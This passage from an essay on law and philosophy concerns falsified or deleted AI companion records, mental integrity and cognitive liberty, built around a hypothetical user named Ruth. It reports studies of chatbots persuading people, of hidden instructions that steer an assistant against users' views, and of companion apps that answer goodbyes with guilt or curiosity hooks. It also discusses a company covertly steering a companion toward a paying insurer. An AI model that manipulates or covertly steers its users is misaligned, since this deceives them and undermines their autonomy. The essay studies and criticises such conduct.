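A chatbot can change people's minds when it is used to persuade them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults each discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people's views 41% further than a 200-word message by the same model, and between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on behaviour too, including whether people give money away.

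These people were talking to a chatbot they had never used, about a subject the researchers had chosen. The experiment closest to paid steering is in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built an assistant with web search and a phone app, and recruited registered voters from three American states to use it. Participants could bring a summary of their preferences from the AI they already used. After giving them four weeks to get used to the assistant, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For one group, hidden instructions told the assistant to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups kept an ordinary assistant.

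Eight weeks later, the hidden arguments had moved people by 0.034 standard deviations, a tiny amount compared with how widely opinions on the subject differ. One of the other groups then had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view, and it moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open argument would shift the result by roughly 21 percentage points and the hidden campaign by one.

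The hidden campaign failed mainly because people's conversations seldom gave the chatbot a natural chance to raise its subject. Universal basic income came up at least once for only 60% of the people targeted, and the researchers reached that share only by adding economic news and suggested topics to the app. If the campaign affected only the people it reached, its effect on them was about 0.06, which is still small. Users notice when a chatbot forces a subject, as they did when Grok brought up South African politics in conversations about baseball.

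The result should reassure people who fear that a company could secretly change how a country votes. It is less reassuring about Ruth, because she raises the subject of insurance herself, just when she is about to buy some. A smaller test on the same platform is closer to her situation. In the third week, Velez and colleagues paid people to talk to the assistant about social media, and for some of them the assistant described it more favorably. Those people's opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and three weeks later the difference was still 0.101.

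The participants also trusted the assistant far less than Ruth trusts hers. Their average trust rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of five during the first month. Nobody has run an experiment in which people relied on a companion for years before it began to mislead them, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to approve one. People's readiness to accept a new chatbot's mistakes without checking them suggests that the effect on a long-standing user would be larger, but that is a guess.

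### Before you go

The studies of politics and writing used general assistants. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied the moment when a user says goodbye to a companion app. They had a language model play the user, chat briefly with a companion and then say it was leaving, 200 times on each of six apps.

On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional tactics to try to keep the user from leaving. The share was 59% on PolyBuzz, 31% on Replika and 13.5% on Chai. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving early, some offered something interesting, and some described the companion grabbing the user by the arm. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health and belongs to a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies.

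The researchers had 1,161 people chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. When Jessie answered with a plain farewell, people sent 0.23 more messages on average and left after 16 seconds. When Jessie said it wanted "to say one more thing", they sent 3.6 more messages and stayed for 98 seconds. That line made people curious, while pushier replies made some angry enough to argue, and many others stayed to be polite. Enjoyment was not the reason they stayed. In a sample of conversations that continued after the goodbye, 75.4% of people said again that they wanted to leave.

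In another experiment, the hook worked equally well on people who had chatted for five minutes and people who had chatted for fifteen. De Freitas and colleagues think a much longer or more intimate relationship might still make some tactics stronger, especially those that rely on guilt. The experiments cover only the next few minutes, so they don't show whether users end up more dependent or just slower to log off.

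Nobody had tampered with these apps, and the replies came after four messages, before any relationship could form. The extended account therefore doesn't apply to these replies, since a companion that someone met five minutes ago is not part of that person's mind. The rival account gives grounds for objecting to the replies even without a relationship.

### Bad reasons and no reasons

Whether tampering with a companion infringes its user's right to mental integrity depends largely on whether it bypasses the user's reasoning or only gives them bad reasons. Cassinadri, drawing on Bublitz, describes control over an outside influence as the ability to detect, filter, engage with and counteract it.

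Political conversations leave people most of this control. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the most persuasive models made the most factual claims in a conversation. Telling a model to supply information made it 27% more persuasive than telling it simply to be as persuasive as it could. So the models persuaded people by giving them reasons to consider, but the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

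Knowing what a chatbot is for seems to help in this kind of conversation. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that people changed their minds less when researchers told them the chatbot's purpose was to persuade them. Telling people they were talking to an AI could add little, since 98% of those who got no label already knew.

The writing assistants are a better candidate for a bypassing influence. People failed to detect the slant, and they couldn't counteract it even when warned about it. The failed warnings alone may not show bypassing, since a warned reader may still accept a good argument. But the same arguments had less effect when presented as a list than as suggestions, so at least part of the shift came from something other than their content.

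Companions that delay a goodbye are harder to classify. A message like "One more thing" gives the user a reason to stay, though possibly a false one. But most of the people who kept talking were saying that they wanted to leave, which suggests that the message was working against their judgment. A delay of a minute and a half is probably too short to infringe a right, but the same delay every night for three years might be enough.

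On this evidence, paid steering usually gives the user bad reasons. The company leaves Ruth's reasoning intact but withholds the fact she needs to reason well. This is serious deception, but it is doubtful whether it counts as interference with her mind. The case for interference is stronger if the steering works by choosing which features of a policy she ever thinks about.

### From a lie to a memory

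Lying to Ruth is different from altering her memory. When someone lies to her, she normally remembers who said it, and if that person turns out to be a liar, she can drop what they told her. If a surgeon altered her memory, she would have no such person to doubt.

The difference can fade. The people who remembered the robbers' car seemed to have forgotten where that detail came from, since they reported it as part of the video. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) describes a related problem. Its 184 adult participants worked on some solutions alone and on others with AI, and later misremembered which ideas had been their own.

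At first Ruth believes the planted entry, which says that Daniel never repaid her, because she trusts her companion. A year later she may simply remember that he didn't, perhaps along with an awkward Christmas at which he avoided the subject. If the company then tells her about the break-in, she may correct the record and still feel that Daniel let her down. By then the outsider has altered a memory in her brain through a process of forgetting that doesn't respond to reasons. Someone who holds the embedded view could call that an infringement of her mental integrity. But whether it happened would depend on how her memory developed, which the outsider could hardly have foreseen.

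### When nobody tells a lie

The rival account has more trouble with deletion. Suppose the outsider deletes the record of the loan without replacing it. When Ruth asks about the loan, the companion says it has no record. She believes nothing false about Daniel, and nobody has persuaded her of anything, but she has lost her only ready way of knowing that he paid.

Bye and Kuhlmann's *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* offers a way to object to tampering without the extended mind, by appealing to cognitive liberty. Someone who reasons with an AI system over a long period has what Bye and Kuhlmann call an "active reasoning environment". They argue that even if the system only supports the person's thinking, systematically disrupting that environment needs a justification proportionate to what it cuts off. Whoever disrupts it should be able to say what they are doing, to whose thinking,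 on what grounds, and how the person could agree or object.

Bye and Kuhlmann were writing about companies and regulators that discourage long or emotional conversations with AI, not about hackers. In one of their examples, a conversation gets too long for the software, which may end it or replace the earlier part with a summary. The memory feature keeps facts about the user, but the exchange in which the user was working out their thoughts is gone. They also complain that the companies that impose these limits decide whether anything important was lost.

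Their principle seems too broad for some of these cases. A library that shortens its opening hours disrupts the reasoning of its regular readers and should have a good reason for doing so, but hardly anyone would say that it infringes their cognitive liberty. A liberty normally requires other people not to interfere, and does not oblige them to keep providing a service. Bye and Kuhlmann could reply that the users they have in mind lose much more than the library's readers do, so the justification should be stronger. That is fair, but their principle then requires a good reason for the disruption and leaves open whether a right is involved.

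It fits tampering better. The outsider who deletes Ruth's record has broken part of a working arrangement rather than declined to provide something, like someone who cuts pages out of a book that a scholar is using. One deletion is hardly systematic, but the outsider has no justification, so even a weak demand for justification condemns the deletion. With this addition, the rival account covers the deletion as well as the lie.

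### The unread entry

The two accounts differ on the unread entry case, in which the outsider changed the record at midnight and changed it back at five, while Ruth slept. On the extended account, if the record was one of her beliefs, the interference was complete at midnight, as Clowes and colleagues suggest for Otto when an intruder rewrites his notebook. On the rival account, the outsider prepared a deception but abandoned it before it affected anything in Ruth's head, so it was only an attempt.

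Even if we call the tampering an attempt, Ruth may still have a complaint. Suppose a stranger poisons the milk in a family's fridge at midnight, regrets it and pours the milk away at five. Nobody drank any, but the stranger wronged the family by putting them in danger. Similarly, Ruth could have woken at three, worrying about money, and asked her companion about Daniel. A right against deception, or against interference with the mind in one's head, can also forbid exposing people to a serious risk of either.

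Such a right can't forbid every risk. The company's own software exposes Ruth to some risk of a false entry every night, as the swapped digits in her tetanus record show, and she accepts that as part of using it. The outsider has no such excuse, because they created the risk on purpose and for no good reason.

A defender of the extended mind can strengthen the argument with a case that involves no risk. Suppose Ruth spent those five hours under a general anaesthetic, with her phone in a hospital locker. She could not have asked anything, so the change endangered nobody. On the rival account, the outsider did nothing to her mind and exposed it to no risk. But Inga would have a complaint against anyone who altered her memory and restored it before she woke, even though she was never in danger of acting on the change. If Ruth's record plays the same role for her as Inga's memory does for Inga,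 Ruth should have the same complaint.

To see whether she has, we should set aside the other things the outsider did, such as breaking into her account and reading about her family. Imagine an engineer at the company whose job allows them to see and edit her records. On a dull night shift, the engineer swaps the entry and later swaps it back, all while Ruth is under the anaesthetic. The engineer has abused their position and deserves to lose it. But without the extended mind theory, it is hard to find a further wrong done to Ruth's mind.

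Defenders could say that this reaction is the prejudice in favour of what is inside the skull that the parity principle was meant to correct. They may be right, but then the case can't support their argument. The argument about tampering was meant to explain why an act that already seems wrong is worse than hacking, but hardly anyone would see a wrong in this case without first accepting the extended mind. Defenders could instead say that the change was too brief and had too little effect to pass Douglas's threshold of significance. That is more plausible, but they would then agree with the rival account that the engineer did not infringe Ruth's right to mental integrity.

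The accounts would still count victims differently. Suppose an attacker falsifies a million people's records overnight, and a thousand of them ask about the false entries before morning. On the rival account, the attacker deceived a thousand people and endangered the rest, while on the extended account the attacker altered a million minds. Either way, the company should tell all million people, because the thousand who asked can't know their answers were false.

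The rival account gives the better verdict on the unread entry. The outsider wronged Ruth by getting into her account, reading its contents and putting her at risk, for five hours, of being deceived about her brother. If she found out, she could reasonably be angry about the intrusion and shaken by how close it came to deceiving her. But it would be strange for her to add that, between midnight and five, she had believed that Daniel owed her £4,000.

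## What the law protects now, and whether it should go further

The outsider committed a crime by changing Ruth's record. Ruth lives in Britain, where the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to get into someone's account without authority. A more serious offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years, covers unauthorised acts intended to impair a computer or the reliability of its data. Under the Act an impairment can be temporary, so putting the entry back at five in the morning would be no defence. What Ruth believed between midnight and five is irrelevant, because the charge concerns the data.

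### Hacking and data protection

Hacking laws prohibit acting without authority, so they work well against outsiders but poorly against companies. In the paid steering case, the company runs the software and can authorise changes to it.

Employees are harder to classify. In 2021 the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia who took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He had not broken the federal hacking law because he was entitled to use the database, even though he misused it. A bored engineer who only read Ruth's records might not have broken that law either. The engineer who swapped her entry and swapped it back would probably have broken British law, under which the test is whether the employer consented to that particular act.

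Data protection law comes closest to describing what the outsider did. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which Britain kept in much the same form after leaving the EU, counts the unlawful alteration of personal data as a breach, alongside theft and loss. The company has to keep Ruth's records accurate and secure, and it has to tell her about a breach that is likely to put her at high risk. The duty to notify might also have applied to the silent correction, because a fault that scrambles people's health records can itself be a breach.

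Neither kind of law treats the record of Daniel's loan differently from any other data. Someone who altered Ruth's loyalty-card points would commit the same offence, though a judge could consider the consequences in sentencing. Anyone who thinks the outsider entered Ruth's mind will find that this description leaves too much out. Human rights law is the obvious place to look for a better one, because it does mention the mind.

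### Mental integrity in human rights law

Article 3 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to respect for their "physical and mental integrity". A group of experts set up by the European Commission called this a fairly broad right, and Ligthart and colleagues report that the group's examples ranged from forced psychiatric treatment to strong noise and brainwashing. The rest of the article is about medicine and biology, including informed consent and a ban on making money from body parts, so its drafters were evidently thinking of doctors and laboratories. The Charter also binds only EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, so it doesn't cover Ruth's case.

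Article 17 of the UN disability convention protects the physical and mental integrity of people with disabilities "on an equal basis with others". This doesn't help Ruth either, but it might help Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease. His lawyer could argue that if nobody may tamper with Inga's memory, equality requires the same protection for the notebook Otto uses as his memory. This is close to a legal version of the parity principle. A court could answer that equality only requires the law to protect Otto's brain as well as it protects Inga's.

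The European Convention on Human Rights binds Britain but never mentions mental integrity. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg has interpreted Article 8, the right to respect for private life, as protecting it. According to Ligthart, Dore-Horgan and Meynen (2026), in *Minds, freedoms and rights*, the case law is scarce, but the court has applied this protection to bullying at school, a well-founded fear of violence and damage to a person's reputation. The court has yet to decide a case like Lucien's, and it is unsettled whether the right covers interference that causes no distress, such as secretly giving someone antidepressants.

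The main guidance is that an interference must have "sufficiently adverse" effects. Having to wear a seatbelt, for example, falls outside Article 8. For the body, the court has set a very low threshold. Swabbing someone's cheek for saliva after they refuse counts as an interference, although it takes seconds and does no harm. If judges treated minds the same way, a single altered belief might be enough. The extended mind thesis would then matter a great deal in court, because one edit to a record could infringe a human right. If judges required distress instead, Ruth might have no complaint until she discovered the edit. On the existing cases, Daniel might have a better claim than his sister, since the false entry made him look like a man who doesn't pay his debts.

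Another obstacle is that the Convention binds states, not hackers or companies, so Ruth would have to show that Britain had failed to protect her. Such a claim can succeed. In *K.U. v Finland* (2008), someone had placed a sexual advertisement on a dating site in the name of a 12-year-old boy, and Finnish law gave the police no way to make the internet provider identify the culprit. The court held that Finland had breached Article 8. But Britain already punishes hacking, so Ruth would struggle to make a similar case unless the police refused to investigate.

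### Freedom of thought

Article 9 of the Convention and Article 18 of the UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protect freedom of thought. Most lawyers treat that protection as absolute, meaning that the state can never justify interfering with thought. But mental integrity under Article 8 is a qualified right, which the state may limit if the law allows it, the aim is legitimate and the means are proportionate.

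The scope of the right therefore depends on what counts as a thought. Ligthart, Dore-Horgan and Meynen describe three readings. The narrow reading covers only religious thought and has almost no defenders left. The moderate reading covers thoughts that matter greatly to how a person lives, such as political convictions. The broadest covers any mental state with content, including a thought about what colour socks to wear.

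The Strasbourg court seems to favour the moderate reading, since it has held that Article 9 covers only views of a certain "cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance". In a British case about Christian schools that wanted to keep corporal punishment, Lord Nicholls thought that a protected belief had to concern "a fundamental problem". A belief about whether Daniel repaid £4,000 would not meet that standard.

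The UN covenant may protect more, because the committee that monitors it has said that freedom of thought extends to "all matters". A lawyer could argue that this includes Ruth's belief about the loan. However, courts have to give the words of a treaty their ordinary meaning, and Ligthart, Dore-Horgan and Meynen doubt on this basis that even feelings and impulses are thoughts. A line in a company's database is much further from what people ordinarily mean by "thought".

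Treating a companion's records as its user's thoughts would also cause problems. Suppose a chemist leaves a paint company after telling her companion the company's secret formulas, and a judge orders her to have them deleted. If the records are her thoughts and thought has absolute protection, no judge could make that order. The qualified right to mental integrity is a better legal basis for protecting a companion's records, if they need protection.

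### Rules on manipulation

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and so leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The system must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

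The secret deal with the insurer could well count as a deceptive technique, and Ruth might have chosen another policy without it. But the policy she bought was decent, so it is hard to see significant harm. The ban also mentions harm to groups, and a regulator might try to add up the losses of a hundred thousand users who each paid slightly too much. It is unclear whether many small losses would count as significant harm.

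Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys argue in a forthcoming article, *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* (2027), that the ban suits companions poorly. The ban concentrates on decisions, whereas a companion may do harm through an attachment that grows over months without anybody intending it. A neighbouring ban in Article 5(1)(b) covers exploiting people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. But Ruth is vulnerable mainly because she has relied on one companion for three years. Teo and colleagues call this kind of vulnerability "emergent" because it develops through use and lawmakers cannot list it in advance.

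Article 15 of the Act also requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. The planted entry fits that description, but the high-risk category covers uses such as hiring and border control and doesn't include ordinary companions.

Older consumer law probably handles paid steering better. The EU's list of practices that are always unfair includes showing search results without disclosing that someone paid for a higher ranking, and this ban requires no proof of harm. A companion that compares policies for its user does much the same job as a search engine. British law also forbids traders to leave out information that an average customer would need to make a decision. Both rules would protect Omar, who signed up after the deal, as much as Ruth. This fits the earlier finding that paid steering is wrong mostly because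 it is concealed.

### Companion laws in California, New York and China

Some recent laws specifically regulate AI companions. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn't noticed* (2025) describes California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025. It requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a suicide prevention protocol, make clear to users that they are talking to an AI, and give minors regular reminders. People injured by a breach of these rules can sue. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have restricted minors' access to companions.

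New York's law took effect in November 2025 and similarly requires a protocol for users who mention suicide or self-harm, and regular reminders that the companion is not human. It defines a companion partly as a system that retains information from earlier sessions to personalise later ones, but it has no rule about who may change that information.

Neither law covers alteration by a third party, because both place duties only on the company that runs the service. A company could also comply fully with both while rewriting its users' memories.

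China went further in 2026 with rules on human-like AI services that, according to *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, prohibit companies from engineering emotional dependence. This might cover a companion that its makers had adjusted to put Ruth off her brother's visits, but it too is a duty on the provider. A December 2025 draft also required providers to protect conversation data with encryption and access controls. Such a rule makes the company answerable for weak security but gives the user no claim against the intruder.

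Bye and Kuhlmann report that major Chinese platforms responded by removing their companion features, which cut millions of users off from their past conversations. For those users, a law against dependence had much the same effect as the withdrawal case. Lawmakers in all three places saw the bond between user and companion mainly as a danger. No statute on companions yet reflects the view behind the tampering argument, that this bond may deserve protection.

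### Cognitive liberty and neurorights

Cognitive liberty is the legal idea closest to a general right over one's own mind. According to the encyclopedia article *Cognitive liberty*, the neuroethicist Wrye Sententia and the lawyer Richard Glen Boire coined the term and defined it as a right to think independently, to use the full power of one's mind and "to engage in multiple modes of thought". The centre they founded to promote it supported Charles Sell, a dentist whom the US government wanted to medicate by force so that he could stand trial for fraud. In 2003 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could do this only under strict conditions.

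The legal scholar Christoph Bublitz developed the idea further, arguing that the law should recognise a right "to self-determine what is on (and in) one's mind" (quoted in Lawrence, 2025). This right would let people use technology to change their own minds or refuse such changes. Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, has made the widest claim. According to *The Battle for Your Brain*, a Judicature article about her 2023 book of the same name, she wants an international right to cognitive liberty that includes freedom of thought, mental privacy, and the right to consent to or refuse changes to our brains and mental experiences.

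Farahany intends cognitive liberty as an update of liberty for the digital age and does not confine it to devices that act on the brain. Her version could therefore cover Ruth's case, since the companion's false answer changes what she believes without her consent, wherever the record is kept. A neighbour's lie can do the same, so any law based on the idea would need a threshold. Farahany also accepts that the right as a whole has to be balanced against its drawbacks for society. Ligthart and colleagues point out that cognitive liberty currently has no explicit basis in human rights law.

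Legislators who have acted on such ideas have mostly protected brains and brain data, through what are called neurorights. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information from it. Two years later, its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company, to delete data its headset had recorded from the brain of Guido Girardi, a former senator. According to Stanford Law School's *Even Chile's Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone*, a bill with more detailed rules has passed the Senate, and a committee of the Chamber of Deputies was still considering it in April 2026. As the title suggests, Chile has not settled how to treat conclusions that software draws about a person's mind in ordinary consumer products.

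UNESCO adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts?* (2026) places it in a debate about neural signals and the inferences that algorithms make from them. A companion's note that Ruth is anxious about money is also an inference about her mind, but the software drew it from her words rather than from neural signals.

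American laws make this limit explicit. California's 2024 law on neural data covers information from measuring a person's nervous system, and excludes anything inferred from other kinds of information. The law would protect Ruth's data if a headset detected her anxiety, but not if a companion inferred it from three years of conversation, although those conversations might reveal far more about her.

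Distinguishing brain data from typed text makes some sense when the worry is about reading minds, because people choose what to type, whereas a headset may pick up things they never meant to reveal. This doesn't explain why the distinction should matter for tampering, since falsifying a record does the same damage whether the information first came from an electrode or a keyboard. Blasi Casagran, in *Neurotechnology and Human Rights in Europe*, finds substantial gaps in European protection because lawmakers wrote the rules without neurotechnology in mind. Laws written only for neurotechnology leave a different gap, because they don't cover tampering with records of what people typed.

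### Redrawing the boundary of the person

Some lawyers and philosophers would close that gap by extending the legal boundary of the person. The US Supreme Court has often praised freedom of thought but has never clearly defined it. In *Freedom of Thought for the Extended Mind*, Blitz (2010) argues that this constitutional freedom should limit officials' power to restrict technology that improves thinking, such as neurofeedback devices, which show people their own brain activity so that they can learn to change it. On this view, people should have a general power to reshape their own thinking, and doing so biologically is only one form of it.

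A companion fits easily under that general power, since Ruth thinks with its help. If Ruth were American, freedom of thought in Blitz's sense would give her an argument if a state banned her companion or if officials secretly rewrote its memory. It would not help her against the outsider or the company, because the Constitution restrains the government.

Palermos's proposals cover private wrongdoers. In a post about his book *Cyborg Rights*, Palermos (2025) argues for rights to extended mental privacy and extended mental integrity, and for freedom from extended assault. He thinks mental integrity needs restating because attempts to influence thought used to go through conversation or the senses, whereas someone who deletes or rewrites the digital contents of an extended mind bypasses all of their victim's defences. He believes the legal and technical means to prevent this already exist, and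 that societies have yet to decide how to use them.

One of those means is design. In Cardiff University's *Mind my extended mind* (2023), he suggested pushing companies to encrypt mental data so that nobody else could get at it, whatever the law might demand. This would work well for a diary, but it is harder with a companion, because the software has to read Ruth's records to answer her questions, and it does that on the company's computers unless the model runs on her phone. Encryption also doesn't prevent paid steering, where the company changes the companion's instructions and leaves the records alone.

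Carter and Palermos would widen the law of assault to cover integrated devices, and there is some precedent for treating interference with an object as interference with the body. In 1967 Emmit Fisher, a Black mathematician, won a case in the Supreme Court of Texas against a hotel whose manager had snatched a plate from his hand in the lunch queue and shouted that the place would not serve him. The manager never touched Fisher's body, but the court ruled that snatching the plate was battery because it was so closely connected with him. Lawyers call this doctrine extended personality.

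Chatterjee (2026), in *From Extended Personality to Extended Minds*, argues that the doctrine should also cover objects integrated with a person's thinking the way clothes and glasses are integrated with the body. Unlawfully damaging or interfering with such an object would then be similar to battery, and reading it without authority would be similar to forcing someone to speak.

The loan record differs from the plate, though, because Fisher was there and felt the plate being taken, and the insult was a large part of the wrong. Ruth was asleep and nobody came near her. The law of battery protects people against offensive contact, while a planted entry works because its victim notices nothing. If somebody snatched the phone out of Ruth's hand, existing doctrine would cover it, and the court would not have to consider the phone's role in her thinking.

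### Whose device counts?

Ruiz Rivera concludes that the extended mind framework is not a reliable basis for legal protection. One reason to accept this is that the framework's supporters disagree. The record of Daniel's loan passes Clark and Chalmers's test but fails the one Palermos favours, so if a judge relied on the theory, the choice of test would in effect decide the case. Inglese and Lavazza (2021), in *What Should We Do With People Who Cannot or Do Not Want...*, see a related difficulty for neurorights, since if minds extend, it becomes hard to say where the human being ends and the machine begins.

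An uncertain boundary does not by itself rule out legal protection. Deibel (2025), in *Demarcation problems in law and neurotechnology*, argues that the lines private law draws around persons and property were never truly stable, and that Roman jurists used hybrid categories to solve practical problems. Legislators could choose one test for extended minds, as they have chosen an age of adulthood.

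The greater difficulty is finding out who passes the test. People can prove their age with a birth certificate, but whether a companion is part of someone's mind depends on how they use it. Palermos himself asked in 2023 how to decide which devices count as extensions of a particular person, and said that this question needed more work before the law could change.

If the outsider were tried for assaulting Ruth's extended mind, the prosecutor would have to prove that the companion was part of her mind on the night of the tampering. The prosecutor would need three years of her conversations to show how often she consulted it, and probably her bank records to show that she never checked what it told her. The defence would search the same material for days when she doubted it, and cross-examine her about how gullible she was. If the companion really is part of her mind, the trial would expose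 more of her mind to strangers than the outsider did. As with consent to updates, a company would have to watch its users just as closely to find out who qualified.

Criminal law also has to give people fair warning of what it forbids. Someone who punches a stranger with an unusually thin skull is responsible for the fracture, even if it was unexpected, and this seems fair because punching anybody is a crime. Extended assault would be different, because whether an outsider had assaulted anyone would depend on the user's private habits, which the outsider could not see. The same edit would be an assault on Ruth but an ordinary computer crime against a neighbour who checked her companion's answers.

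If legislators presumed that every companion's records are part of its user's mind, nobody would need to study Ruth's habits. But the presumption would cover people who barely use their companions, and it would apply whether or not the extended mind thesis is true. A law meant to protect everyone's records might as well do so directly, without a presumption about minds.

### Protecting records by what they do

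Lawmakers often protect things because of what they do for people. In California, deliberately injuring a guide dog while it is working is a separate offence, and a court can order the offender to pay for a replacement. This protection doesn't depend on showing that the dog is part of its owner's eyesight.

Judges have reasoned about phones in a similar way. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested, although they can search the person's pockets without one. Chief Justice John Roberts remarked that a visitor from Mars might think phones were "an important feature of human anatomy". But the Court based this protection on how much a phone reveals about its owner's life, without deciding whether the phone is part of the owner's mind.

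A law on companions could do the same for tampering. It could protect any record that a service keeps about a user for the user to rely on later, and make it an offence to knowingly falsify or delete such a record without the user's authority. The offence would apply to the company too, which would close the main gap in the hacking laws. The law would need an exception for repairs that restore what the user entered, and probably another for routine tidying that the company had clearly explained. The company would also have to log every change and show the user the log on request. Ruth could then tell tampering from routine tidying, which she could not do from the conversation alone.

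Advice needs different rules because it changes from one question to the next. For paid steering, the law could require the companion to disclose any payment in the answer itself. For updates, a 2019 EU directive on digital content already offers a model. It lets a company alter a service during a contract only if the contract allows it and gives a valid reason. If the change leaves customers noticeably worse off, the company has to notify them in advance in a form they can keep, such as an email, and let them leave without charge. The website notice that Ruth never saw would not meet this requirement.

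Speed matters too, since a false record may do its damage long before a criminal trial. Tech Policy Press' *Habeas Cogitationem* discusses urgent legal remedies for people whose cognitive liberty is under threat and who cannot wait for a trial. A judge who had only to decide whether someone had altered a record could order the company to freeze and restore Ruth's account within days, but Ruth might wait years if the judge first had to decide whether the record was part of her mind.

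A focus on function could also support the opposite conclusion. Chatterjee argues in *A Functionalist Theory of Legal Persons* that the law should draw the boundaries of persons by function and let them depart much further from the boundaries of the body. If a record functions as a memory, a defender of this view will say that calling the offence "falsifying a record" misdescribes an attack on a person. This objection has some force, since the names of crimes matter to victims. But judges can still consider what the falsehood led Ruth to do, and a more impressive name would require proving in court how her mind works.

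The proposal also leaves out Otto's notebook, which may look arbitrary because the notebook started the debate. But Otto needs the protection less, since he owns the notebook and can sue for property damage if someone tears out a page. Ruth doesn't own her companion, so she needs a claim that doesn't depend on ownership.
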